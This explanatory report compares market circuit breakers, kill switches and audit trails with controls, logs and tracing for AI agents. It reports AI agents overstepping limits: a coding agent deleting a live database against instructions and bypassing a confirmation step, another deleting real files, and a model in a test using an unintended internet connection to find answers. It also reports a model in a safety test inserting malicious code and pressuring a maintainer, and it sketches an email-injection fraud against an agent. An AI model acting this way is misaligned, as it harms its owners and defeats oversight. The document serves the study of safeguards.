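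Cloud hosts can reach some of those private copies because the most capable open models need specialised computers, which few people own and many users rent. A host can shut down a machine whatever model it runs, but it may struggle to know which machine to shut down, since it often sees little more than how busy each one is and which addresses it contacts. An agent sending thousands of harmful messages may look like an ordinary business system, and a mistaken shutdown would stop any other work on the same machine. The host would probably wait for a complaint from outside, and the harm would have begun by then.

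The operator of an agent marketplace, where people find agents to install, knows who published each agent and can remove any of them from the list. This helps most when many people have installed the same faulty agent. The marketplace would be much more like an exchange if agents also negotiated and completed their deals there, because the operator could then refuse individual offers.

Large online shops already have some power to refuse agents. According to a September 2026 TechSpot headline, Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent and planned to block Google's and OpenAI's. But a shop may have commercial as well as safety reasons to keep out a competitor's agent, whereas an exchange must apply published rules to all its members. Agent owners would have good reason to distrust an operator that could halt its rivals' agents at will.

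Software registries distribute packages, ready-made pieces of code that both agents and human programmers build on. Withdrawing a package stops new downloads but leaves installed copies running, and it can harm projects that depend on the package. In 2016 a programmer removed an 11-line package called left-pad from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, and other people's projects failed to build until npm restored it about two hours later. The removal took away a harmless input that many others relied on, much as the pauses of August 2015 took away prices.

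Some of the most useful checking happens before code reaches a registry. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Markus Brunnermeier, 2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with safeguards deliberately turned off. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The maintainer refused. They understood the proposed change and had real authority, but only over one project.

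The payment network most resembles an exchange. Each card payment has an amount, and the network or the bank that issued the card can decline it before it goes through. Banks and merchants have already accepted common rules, including procedures for reversing disputed payments. A network could refuse every payment above $500 from credentials that banks issue to agents without knowing anything about the models behind them, so the limit would also apply to an open model on someone's home computer.

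That would work only if agents used such credentials. If an agent pays with its owner's ordinary card number, the payment may look like the owner's own purchase. The limit would also not prevent harm that requires no payment. For example, the tenant's assistant could fill the calendars of a hundred heating engineers with fake appointments.

Several of these organisations can sometimes cover each other's gaps. If an agent runs an open model on a rented machine, the model provider can't stop it, but the cloud host can shut down the machine and the payment network can refuse its purchases. The organisations would need a quick way to identify the agent to each other and some agreement on when to act. This doesn't settle how many of the agents involved they must reach for a halt to work.

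### The Bank of England's interest and Brunnermeier's doubts

Central banks have begun to discuss wider switches for trading, where operators already have the position and authority that are missing elsewhere. Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond similarly to the same prompts, they could make price swings larger in a crisis. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, on simulations to find out which features of agents cause them to act as a herd.

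Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not propose a particular switch.

In September 2026, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for the authorities to agree on a common method for testing AI models that improve themselves, and for intervening when necessary, according to *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026). Another article on his proposal was headlined *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026). *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (Harding, 2026) reported his view that people must understand and control powerful AI before they address its regulation. Bailey's proposal would therefore apply to AI models,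 perhaps before their release, whereas the guardrails in Breeden's speech would apply to trading.

Brunnermeier, an economist at Princeton University, is more sceptical. In his paper for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers in August 2026, he calls circuit breakers and kill switches "partly an illusion". He is referring to a scenario in which AI agents can anticipate how people will respond but people cannot reliably interpret or predict the agents. He describes the exercise as speculative and thinks the benefits of AI in finance will probably outweigh the risks.

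He accepts that circuit breakers have helped contain flash crashes by giving people time to work out what is happening and letting slower traders step in. In his scenario, however, agents could exploit the circuit breakers. An agent might strengthen the magnet effect by selling as the threshold approaches. It might also set off a halt to lock out its rivals, or take a position that will profit when trading reopens.

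Brunnermeier expects even more trouble from a kill switch for AI trading. Programs provide most of the standing offers to buy and sell, so shutting them off in a crisis would remove most of those offers. It would also interrupt hedges and could set off a chain of demands for more collateral. If society came to depend on AI trading, the switch might become impossible to use, because human traders could not replace the programs.

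The objection to kill switches is stronger than the objection to halts because it would apply even to today's trading programs, whether or not people understand them. A switch that removed only AI traders would leave everyone else in a market with few buyers. A market-wide halt avoids part of this problem because it stops buyers and sellers together, and they can return together in an auction. The objection to halts depends on agents learning to exploit them, which is a prediction for now, although the magnet effect gives ordinary traders a motive to do something similar.

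Brunnermeier also argues that people hesitate to buy during a fall they cannot explain, particularly if they may need to sell again soon and the price could fall further in the meantime. In 2010, the fall in shares ended when buyers returned, and those buyers could trust the prices of a few minutes earlier. If AI agents had set the earlier prices for reasons nobody understood, fewer people might have taken the risk. A halt would then give people time to decide whether to buy, but no price they trusted to base the decision on.

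His remedy is to divide the market in advance, with one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the fast venue failed, regulators could switch it off and let essential trading move to the slow one. Having that alternative makes the kill switch more credible. The division would also keep people in practice at trading, though it would make ordinary trading less efficient, a drawback he accepts.

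Breeden raises a similar possibility for cyber attacks, asking whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in a Ukrainian banking programme launched in 2022. A company would face the same problem if it had handed its customer orders to an agent and no longer employed anyone who could process them. It could switch the agent off in seconds, but that would also stop it from processing orders.

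### What could trigger a halt without a price

A share price is a useful trigger because many kinds of trouble affect it, and an attacker must usually spend or risk money to move it. Agents that send emails, change code and book appointments produce no equivalent number.

The simplest substitute is a count of actions. For example, a mail provider could pause all messages from agents whenever the number sent in a minute exceeds three times the average of the previous hour. A manufacturer urgently warning its customers about a dangerous product could trigger the pause. So could someone sending junk email to silence a competitor's agents, since junk email costs almost nothing to send. Fifty emails with the wrong bank details would still go through because they would be too few to trigger it.

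Failures may be more informative than activity. A sudden rise in bounced emails, rejected bookings, reversed code changes or disputed payments suggests that something has gone wrong, whatever the agents were trying to do. But some of these signs appear late; a cardholder, for example, may not dispute a payment for weeks. They can also be absent when a problem spreads between agents and none of them has been compromised. With the two booksellers on Amazon, every price change was valid and neither program reported an error.

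Spending per minute is the closest equivalent to a price. It has a unit, payment networks can measure it quickly, and raising it artificially costs money unless the payments are later reversed. A bank could compare an agent's spending with its recent average, as the price bands do with share prices. A gradual rise would not trigger this check, just as a steady fall does not trigger the price bands, so the bank would also need a fixed limit.

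Alerts from monitoring models can cover actions that have no natural unit, and OpenAI already uses them to pause individual research jobs. They are harder to use for a wide halt. Suppose monitors examined ten million agent tasks a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, producing 10,000 false alerts, or about seven a minute. Pausing each flagged task might be acceptable, but stopping every agent after a single alert would not. A jump from seven alerts a minute to seventy, mostly about the same tool, would be better evidence that a wide halt was needed. Companies with different monitors would still have to make their counts comparable before agreeing on a threshold.

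Agents might also learn to stay just below any threshold. Brunnermeier argues that cleverer counterparties can exploit a central bank's finely tuned rules, and he prefers strict, blunt rules, with genuine randomness where the authorities need to be unpredictable. An operator of agents could set a simple spending ceiling and randomly inspect spending below it. The inspections would make it riskier to split one large harmful payment into many small ones.

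Separate limits for each channel look more practical than one trigger for all agents. A mail provider could act on bounced messages, a payment network on spending and a registry on suspicious packages, without agreeing on whether agents in general were having problems. Such limits are closer to the price bands for single shares than to a market-wide halt. They carry the risk seen in August 2015, when many separate pauses deprived healthy traders of information they needed.

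Restarting paused agents would need its own rules. An exchange can reopen by auctioning the waiting orders at a single price, but emails, bookings and code changes have no common price for clearing a backlog. If a provider paused a million agents for ten minutes and then released them together, many would retry their unfinished tasks at once and could trigger the same limits again. The provider could release them in batches, starting with urgent work, but it would need a way to distinguish urgent tasks, such as a patient's prescription, from those that can wait, such as a restaurant booking.

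## Audit trails and knowing who acted

On the evening of 6 May 2010, exchanges announced which trades they would cancel, but regulators did not publish their main explanation of the crash until 30 September. An exchange can cancel a trade using only its own log, which contains the share, the price, the time and the brokers on each side. But investigators explaining a crash must follow orders from venue to venue and back to the customers who sent them, and no single record of US share trading allowed that in 2010.

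### What investigators had in 2010

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) describes the older sources, including a request system known as the electronic blue sheets. Brokers had to supply the customer's name and address with each trade, but the system covered only completed trades, so it omitted orders that customers changed or cancelled. In 2010 it also gave the date of each trade but not the time, a serious gap when investigating a crash that lasted minutes.

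FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, ran a separate trail that included orders, but it did not yet cover shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange, such as Procter & Gamble and Accenture. Public price feeds gave the time of every trade but did not identify the customer. Investigators had to combine these sources, and two sets of records might have no field in common. In a letter to the SEC, FINRA (2026) quotes the agency's 2012 finding that the data were insufficient "to accurately or comprehensively reconstruct" the order books of that day.

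The missing trail was probably not the only cause of the delay. The futures exchange had account numbers for its trades from the start, yet the full explanation of the fall in futures also came in September. Staff had released preliminary findings on 18 May, 12 days after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in west London, with spoofing. Spoofing means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. They alleged that he had spoofed the E-mini futures market on many days, including 6 May 2010. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, though people still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

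A consolidated trail for shares would not have exposed Sarao, because he traded futures on a single exchange that already had his orders. Somebody had to examine the cancelled orders and suspect a pattern, because spoofing leaves little trace in a list of completed trades, which is what Kirilenko and colleagues studied.

### One trail for shares and options

In July 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and they reported the system complete in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

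Each firm that handles an order files a report each time it receives, passes on, changes, cancels or executes it. A report contains the time, the security, terms such as price and quantity, and the firm's own number for the order. Suppose the fund's mistaken order to sell 500,000 shares reaches its broker as order B17. The broker sends 300,000 shares to one exchange as X204 and 200,000 to another as Y61, and reports both numbers. The exchanges report the orders they received under the same numbers, so the CAT can link all the reports and give them one identifier. A separate code for the customer lets regulators find the same fund's orders through other brokers.

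The firms' clocks must also agree. Legis1 reports that the rule the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards and check them before the market opens and again during the day. Clocks used only for manual orders could be up to a second out. Two clocks within the 50-millisecond limit could still differ by a tenth of a second if one ran fast and the other slow. In the busiest 14 seconds of the 2010 crash, the 16 fast accounts traded about 190 futures contracts every tenth of a second. At that speed, time stamps from different firms cannot always establish which event came first. The chain of order numbers can establish the sequence only for events in the life of the same order.

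The CAT plan approved in 2016 allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The SEC had expected it to cost about $56 million a year. The exchanges' original 2025 budget was over $248 million, or roughly $1.60 for every million events recorded in 2024. After several rounds of cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million.

Brokers and exchanges have fought over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 funding order but left the trail in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The SEC approved a new funding order in March 2026, which the American Securities Association and Citadel Securities also challenged. SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade body, supported their challenge in its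 *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026). A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the trail at all.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the CAT itself with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same information, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost* (Randall, 2026). The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

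The trail covers shares and options but not futures, so investigators of another crash that began in E-mini futures and spread to shares would still have to combine two sets of records.

### Too late to stop a crash

A complete Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would not have stopped the 2010 flash crash, because Rule 613 gives firms until 8 am on the next trading day to report, and the crash lasted 36 minutes. Exchanges see their own orders immediately, but the five-second pause in futures trading did not depend on knowing who had placed them.

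Records made the cancellations possible and helped investigators trace the crash. They may also deter misconduct, although this is harder to measure. The SEC reports that regulators use the CAT's data on changed and cancelled orders to investigate spoofing, which gives traders who know this a reason not to spoof. Yet Sarao traded on an exchange that kept records of his orders, and that did not deter him. Records probably deter people only if they expect someone to examine them.

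### A payment to the wrong account

Agents also leave records, but these are kept in separate places. Suppose a small software company has an agent that answers its email and updates its website. On Monday a fraudster emails the agent a notice that the company has changed banks. The agent treats the notice as genuine and edits the payment page, which the company keeps with a code host. On Tuesday a customer's agent reads the page and sends $4,800 for an annual licence to the fraudster's account.

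The entries below reflect how such services normally work.

| Organisation | What it logs | Its identifier | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | Sender, recipient, delivery time, usually the message itself | Message number | What the agent did after reading it |
| Code host | Lines changed, time, account or access token | Number of the edit | The email that led to the edit |
| Payment firm | Amount, payer, recipient, time | Payment number | The web page that supplied the account details |
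| Each agent's model provider | Text into and out of the model, time, customer account | Session number | Events outside the model, the other agent's session |

Even if all these logs were accurate, none would contain an identifier from another log. They also wouldn't always show that an agent was involved. If the software company's agent used an employee's access token, the code host would list the employee as the person who made the edit.

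An investigator could work backwards from the page the customer's agent read, if the agent saved it. The code host's history records when the account number changed, and the software company can check what its agent was doing just before then. But the investigator would have to request records from several organisations, any of which may have deleted them or may refuse to share them without a court order.

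The payment firm does not have to wait for this before trying to recover the money. It can look up every payment to the fraudster's account and try to recall them all, even if it knows nothing about the email. Exchanges similarly cancelled trades by price in 2010, before anyone could explain the crash.

A shared task number would help trace actions across agents. A sample log entry in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) for one agent passing work to another includes both agents' identities, the permissions used, the outcome, the step that led to this one and a number for the whole job, so it resembles the CAT's chain of orders. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log without this link, in which agent A hands a task to agent B and B calls an outside service, but the log shows only B's call and not that A started the task.

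In the fraud, though, neither agent gave the other a task. The customer's agent only read a web page, so the two agents would have different job numbers and the trail would break where the error passed between the companies. The CAT has a similar limit, since it links the stages of one order but not one trader's sale to another trader's reaction. But many of those reactions are to public prices, and investigators can look up those prices afterwards. They may have no record of which web pages an agent read.

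### The text behind an action

The fraud began with a false sentence in an email, which a log of actions could omit. The sample entry in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has no field for what an agent has read. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that investigators must be able to trace which retrieved text influenced each action, because a malicious instruction in a document can pass through several reasoning steps before causing a harmful tool call. For the $4,800 payment, that would mean keeping the version of the web page that supplied the account number.

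Even this would establish only that the agent had read the page. If it had read thirty documents before acting, investigators might have to run it again without one of them to see whether it acted differently. Investigators might need many runs, because models do not always respond the same way twice.

Investigators in 2010 also needed more than the exchange's records, which contained the mutual fund company's orders but not the 9% rule that set their pace. The company could state that rule exactly, but a company that uses a language model usually cannot give a comparable rule for the model's decisions.

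In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the attack began on 11 July, and the company shut the intruders out two days later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. Despite this detailed record, the company still did not know who was responsible when it announced the attack on 16 July.

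Five days later OpenAI confirmed that its own models had broken in during a test of their hacking ability. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its role after an internal investigation, when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned they already had been. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show how evidence can be split between the victim, who sees the harmful actions, and the model provider, which has logs tied to an account, when neither can easily find the other.

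### Naming the agent and its owner

Alan Chan and co-authors have proposed ways to attach responsibility to agents before anything goes wrong. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent ID that holds information about one running copy of an agent, possibly including a certificate about its behaviour and a link to a person or company whose identity has been checked. Banks and courts need a person or company to deal with because an agent is not a legal entity. The paper proposes making this link possible, but not necessarily compulsory.

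*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate ID for each copy of an agent. If a company runs 500 copies of the same agent, investigators can't tell from a model identifier alone which one acted. *SARC* (2026) adds that the log must distinguish the agent from the user it acts for. Otherwise, the employee whose token the agent used to edit the payment page might get the blame.

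*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) is a design for agents that work across organisations. The organisation that receives a request checks the sender's identity and logs the agent, model, time and tool in a signed entry. Each entry also includes a hash of the previous entry (a short code calculated from its contents), so later changes to old entries would be detectable. The log stores the details of the tool call only as a hash, so an investigator cannot read them there but can check an existing copy against the hash. Like the CAT, the log does not block actions; separate checks decide whether to allow them.

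*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests that agents should also sign important actions with their own private keys. That would make it harder for an owner to deny an action, but a signature on the edit to the payment page would not reveal that the bank details were false.

Standards bodies have started working on agent identity. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on applying existing identity standards to agents. One such standard, OAuth, lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. OAuth could help the code host tell the agent from the employee, but it would not connect the edit to the email or the payment.

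The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, to log events automatically. The companies that supply or use these systems must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for these uses until as late as December 2027. An agent that answers email and edits a website would probably fall outside the high-risk category. The Act also does not require different companies' logs to share an identifier, so two companies could both comply and still be unable to link their records.

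There is little data on how many organisations can trace their agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, which sells identity software, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a responsible person in all their environments. An organisation that can trace nine of its ten systems would fail this test, so the result does not support the paper's inference that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack accountability. The survey does suggest that tracing is patchy even inside single organisations, where it should be easiest.

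### Privacy and tracing on request

Some critics of the CAT object to the information it collects as well as its cost. Randall reports that the head of the American Securities Association called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" and warned of hackers and warrantless government surveillance. *Victory for liberty*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, describes the CAT as one of the most intrusive surveillance programmes in finance.

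The SEC has accepted part of this objection. In January 2026 it ended the requirement to collect customers' names, addresses and birth years, and allowed the exchanges to delete those already stored. Regulators can still follow a customer across the market by code and request the name from a broker. That takes longer, but it keeps the names out of the central database.

Agents' logs could reveal much more than records of share orders do. The text an agent reads may include medical letters, private messages or trade secrets, and investigators may need that text to find the cause of an error.

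Chocron and colleagues propose to trace an agent only after someone reports harm. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a made-up reference code in a message or web page that the agent will read. The body notes when the agent reads the code, then asks model providers to search their logs from around that time. A provider that finds the code can identify the customer account behind the agent and warn or suspend it. Providers search their own logs, so the authorised body does not see unrelated customers' text. Ordinary users do not have to register their agents or constantly disclose who they are. The researchers report near-perfect detection when the agent's owner does not try to evade it.

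A fraudster could evade it by having another program paraphrase everything before it reached the model. The researchers therefore use traits that survive paraphrasing, such as a caller's mood, topic and habits of conversation. Any one trait is common, so the provider looks for a combination. Suppose the authority picks five traits, each appearing independently in 10% of conversations. All five would appear by chance in one conversation in 100,000. If the provider accepts any four of the five, in case its software misses one, the chance rises to about one in 2,200. A search of 100,000 conversations would then produce about 46 false matches instead of one, so investigators would need other evidence before acting against an account.

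The researchers tested 30 such traits in conversations. To rule out a match on four, a fraudster would have to remove 27 of the 30 from everything the agent received. The agent needs much of this information to respond convincingly, so removing it should also make the agent less useful to the fraudster.

This method only partly answers the privacy objection. It does not require a central database, but providers must keep their customers' text long enough to search it, and a thief could steal that text too. It also does not work for agents whose models run entirely on their owners' machines, because no provider has a log to search. Storing text for less time protects more people but leaves less time to discover a problem. If a provider deletes its logs after 30 days and the software company notices the missing $4,800 after 45, the provider will no longer have the logs it needs to search.

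## Orders compared with open-ended actions in email, code, payments and physical services

Records mostly help after a failure has done some damage. Brokers and exchanges can also limit damage in advance, because a share order is simple enough that a program can often calculate the most it could directly cost before the order reaches the market. AI agents' tool calls are far more varied, and for many of them no such calculation exists.

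### An order as five fields

A basic order needs only five pieces of information.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Instrument | Shares in one named company |
| Side | Buy |
| Quantity | 10,000 |
| Price limit | $50 |
| Duration | Until the end of today |

Real order formats have more fields, but most hold a code or a number within a permitted range. Cboe's *New Order Message Fields*, part of the US exchange operator's technical guide, uses one character to mark an order as buy or sell and limits the quantity to 999,999 shares. A missing field can also have a fixed meaning. Under the widely used FIX standard for sending orders, an order with no stated duration lasts for the day, according to FIX Trading Community's *Trade Appendix*.

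The most that the example order can spend, apart from fees, is the quantity multiplied by the price limit:

10,000 × $50 = $500,000

The buyer may spend less than its order allows, because sellers may accept $49.80 or offer only 3,000 shares. If the company later goes bankrupt, the buyer loses only what it paid.

Suppose the buyer has $600,000 of credit with its broker and already has another buy order waiting that could cost $150,000. Together the two orders could cost $650,000, so the broker's program rejects the new one. This check does not depend on why the buyer wants the shares or whether they are a good investment.

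Some orders have no fixed maximum cost. A market order has no price limit, so a program can only estimate the order's cost from current prices. A short seller sells borrowed shares and must buy them back later, at a price that could in principle rise without limit.

Brokers also test for likely mistakes. Matrix Executions' *SEC Rule 15c3-5* (2022) describes one broker's checks on options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a set price. For options trading at $5 or less, the broker rejects an order if its price limit is at least 50 cents worse for the customer than the current market price. The rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also covers orders sent over a short period and orders that look like duplicates, so splitting a mistake into small orders should not defeat the checks. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management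 Controls* (2014) confirms that the controls must cover every order, whether a person or a program enters it.

The simple format of an order makes good checks possible, but firms still fail to build them properly. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists firms that left certain types of order out of their checks, or ran separate systems without considering a customer's activity across all of them.

### What a cancelled trade leaves behind

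The $500,000 ceiling covers only what the buyer spends. A trade also produces a public price, and other people may act on it.

On 3 June 2024, a technical fault at the New York Stock Exchange made Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares appear to fall from about $622,000 to about $185 within seconds. The exchange quickly paused trading. According to Interactive Brokers' *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024), news of the fall spread on social media, and some of the broker's customers sent market orders to buy during the pause, presumably hoping to pay about $185. Trading resumed at $648,000, and within 98 seconds the price peaked at $741,971, which some customers paid.

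The exchange said it would cancel the erroneous trades below about $604,000, according to Bloomberg's *Interactive Brokers Books $48 Million Loss on NYSE Glitch* (2024). The cancellations put both sides of each trade back where they had started, but did not help people who had sent orders because they saw the false price. The exchanges declined to cancel those later purchases, and Interactive Brokers took over many of them from its customers and lost about $48 million.

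A price limit would have protected these customers, because an order to buy one share for at most $1,000 would have gone unfilled. The broker also blames the exchange for reopening without dealing with a large excess of buy orders, though the broker had $48 million at stake in that argument.

A trade can therefore be exactly reversed only for the buyer and the seller. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that during the 2010 crash, firms whose automatic systems had shut down considered the prospect of cancelled trades when deciding whether to resume trading.

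### Why a tool call usually has no ceiling

A tool call has fields, as an order does. A call to send an email might have a recipient, a subject and a message. Unlike the fields in an order, the message can contain anything, and the harm depends on what it contains, who receives it and what they do next.

Suppose an agent emails a customer the wrong account number for paying an invoice. A program can confirm that the email address exists and that the message is under a size limit, but it cannot calculate the greatest possible loss, because that depends on how much the customer owes, whether the customer checks the number and whether anyone forwards the message to other customers.

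The possible damage from code is even harder to estimate, because one short line can delete a company's files while a thousand lines may only change a website's appearance. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish running. Similar limits apply to most questions about what programs do. Automatic tools can still find many specific faults, and they work better on simple or restricted programs, but no tool can reliably estimate the cost of the worst outcome for every program an agent might write.

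A rigid format does not solve this by itself, as PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, found in April 2026. The company kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. Its coding agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details. On its own initiative, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of online storage, which held the company's live database. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

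An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's database with one call, which led to a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS's founder said the call had also wiped the volume's backups. Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the call had made the backups appear unavailable and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site.

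The command had only one field, the volume's ID number. Railway's software could check that the number was valid and that the login token allowed the deletion, and both were true. But nothing in the number showed that a business depended on the volume. The $500,000 ceiling on the share order is possible because the order contains the quantity and the price. For a deletion, a program would have to look up the equivalent facts, such as whether the volume is in use and when somebody last copied it elsewhere. A host could then refuse to delete any volume that a live service had used in the past day. That rule is crude, but it would probably have stopped this deletion.

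### What permissions, fixed formats, sandboxes and approval can check

A permission scope sets what a login token allows its holder to do. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. The PocketOS agent found a token for the whole account stored on a computer. A token limited to the test environment would have blocked the deletion of the live database. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make clear which scope to pick, and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required.

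Scopes restrict what an agent can reach, but they do not distinguish good uses of a permission from bad ones. An agent that clears out old test data needs permission to delete, and that permission also lets it delete the wrong test data.

Fixed tool formats have a similar weakness. A booking tool might accept only dates in the next month and customer numbers from an existing list. These limits block impossible bookings, but a program cannot tell from a valid date whether it is the one the customer wanted. Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the predefined tools in Railway's connection for agents make it impossible for an agent to go rogue, since deleting a volume was itself a predefined command.

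Even an agent that can only send share orders may decide what to send after reading free text. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested three language models that each held a position in a share, and all three sold their entire position after one fake headline. A pre-trade check would find nothing wrong with the fields of such an order. The paper also reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents, none of which describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond.

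A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can run code without touching real systems, so people can watch what the code does before they use it elsewhere. However, real customers do not read emails or make payments inside a sandbox, so a test there reveals little about how people would react. The sandbox may also fail to isolate the agent completely. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection during a test to search for the answers.

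Telling an agent to stay inside a boundary is a much weaker safeguard than enforcing the boundary. In September 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Code deleted about 48,000 real project files in 103 seconds, despite instructions to change only a test copy. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent misread where the test copy ended because of a directory junction, a Windows feature that makes a folder stored in one place also appear in another. If the agent's account had lacked permission to change the real files, the same mistake would have produced an error message instead of deleting them.

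Human approval is the only one of these controls that can test whether an action makes sense. A person can ask why a routine login problem requires the deletion of a database. But people need time and enough information to judge. If a company's 500 agents each made 200 tool calls a day, and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each call, the reviews would take about 830 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 100 people. Many reviewers would soon approve calls without reading them. Breeden, of the Bank of England, said relying on a person to check every agent action is unlikely to be realistic.

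Companies can reserve approval for the most dangerous actions. Railway's dashboard collects proposed changes and shows them together before any take effect. Railway's manual also describes a command for deleting stored files that blocks AI agents, so a person must run it. Such controls protect only the access routes on which a company has installed them. PocketOS's agent bypassed the dashboard's confirmation step by sending its request directly to Railway's API.

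### Email

Mail providers check who is sending a message, scan it for spam and malware, and count how many messages the account has sent. Google, for example, limits a personal Gmail account to about 500 messages a day. That would slow an agent that mistakenly wrote to everyone in a large customer database.

Email also has old protections against endless loops. Every server that passes on a message adds a line to its header, the technical information sent with the text, and servers reject a message with too many of these lines. Automatic replies such as holiday notices can carry a label so that other automatic systems do not answer them.

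These protections suit simple automatic replies and messages that circulate unchanged. Two AI agents that keep answering each other write a new message each time, so the count of servers starts again. An agent that works through its owner's mailbox may also leave out the label, because its emails look like the owner's. If the two agents sent one message a minute between them, each would send 720 a day, and a limit of 500 each would stop them after almost 17 hours.

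An email provider can suspend an account and hold messages it has not yet sent, but most emails arrive within seconds. Gmail's "undo send" works only because Gmail waits up to 30 seconds before sending. Outlook can recall some messages sent within the same organisation, but not from an outsider's mailbox on another system. Providers can also remove dangerous messages from the mailboxes they run, though the recipient may already have acted on them.

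The sender of a mistaken message can usually only write a correction. This can work well for a wrong meeting time but works badly for confidential information. The correction may also arrive too late if another agent has already acted on the first message or passed it on, much as a software worm spreads.

### Code and stored data

Programmers can undo changes to a project's files with version control, which stores each saved version. They can also run automatic tests and ask a colleague to review a change before it goes live. If a company's agent puts the wrong account number on its payment page, the company can restore the old page in moments, but this does not bring back a payment that a customer has already made to the wrong account.

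Removing a published code package is less dependable because installed copies keep running. npm also restricted removals after the left-pad episode. Publishers can generally withdraw a new package within 72 hours if no other package in the registry depends on it, and stricter conditions apply after that.

Passwords and other secrets need a different remedy. If an agent publishes a password in a public project, deleting it from the latest version leaves it in the stored history and in any downloaded copies, so the owner has to cancel it and create a new one. The old password then stops working, but this does not reverse anything a thief has already done with it. The same remedy is not available for a leaked medical record, because the record cannot be replaced.

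Deleted data can be recovered only if a copy survives. On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, but it deleted his autumn syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross reports that Baude recovered them only because the storage service Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them. The PocketOS data survived for a similar reason. A backup offers much less protection if the agent can delete it with the same permission it uses for the original.

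Hosts can also add a delay before a deletion becomes final. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that volumes deleted through its programming interface would be recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already were. Abdelwahab summarises the approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The delay helps when somebody notices the loss quickly, as a company whose service has stopped surely will, but not when someone looks for old tax records two weeks later and finds them gone.

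#### The CrowdStrike update

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. The company sent the update itself, rather than through an AI agent, and had strong control over its own system. Even so, repairing the damage took far longer than withdrawing the update.

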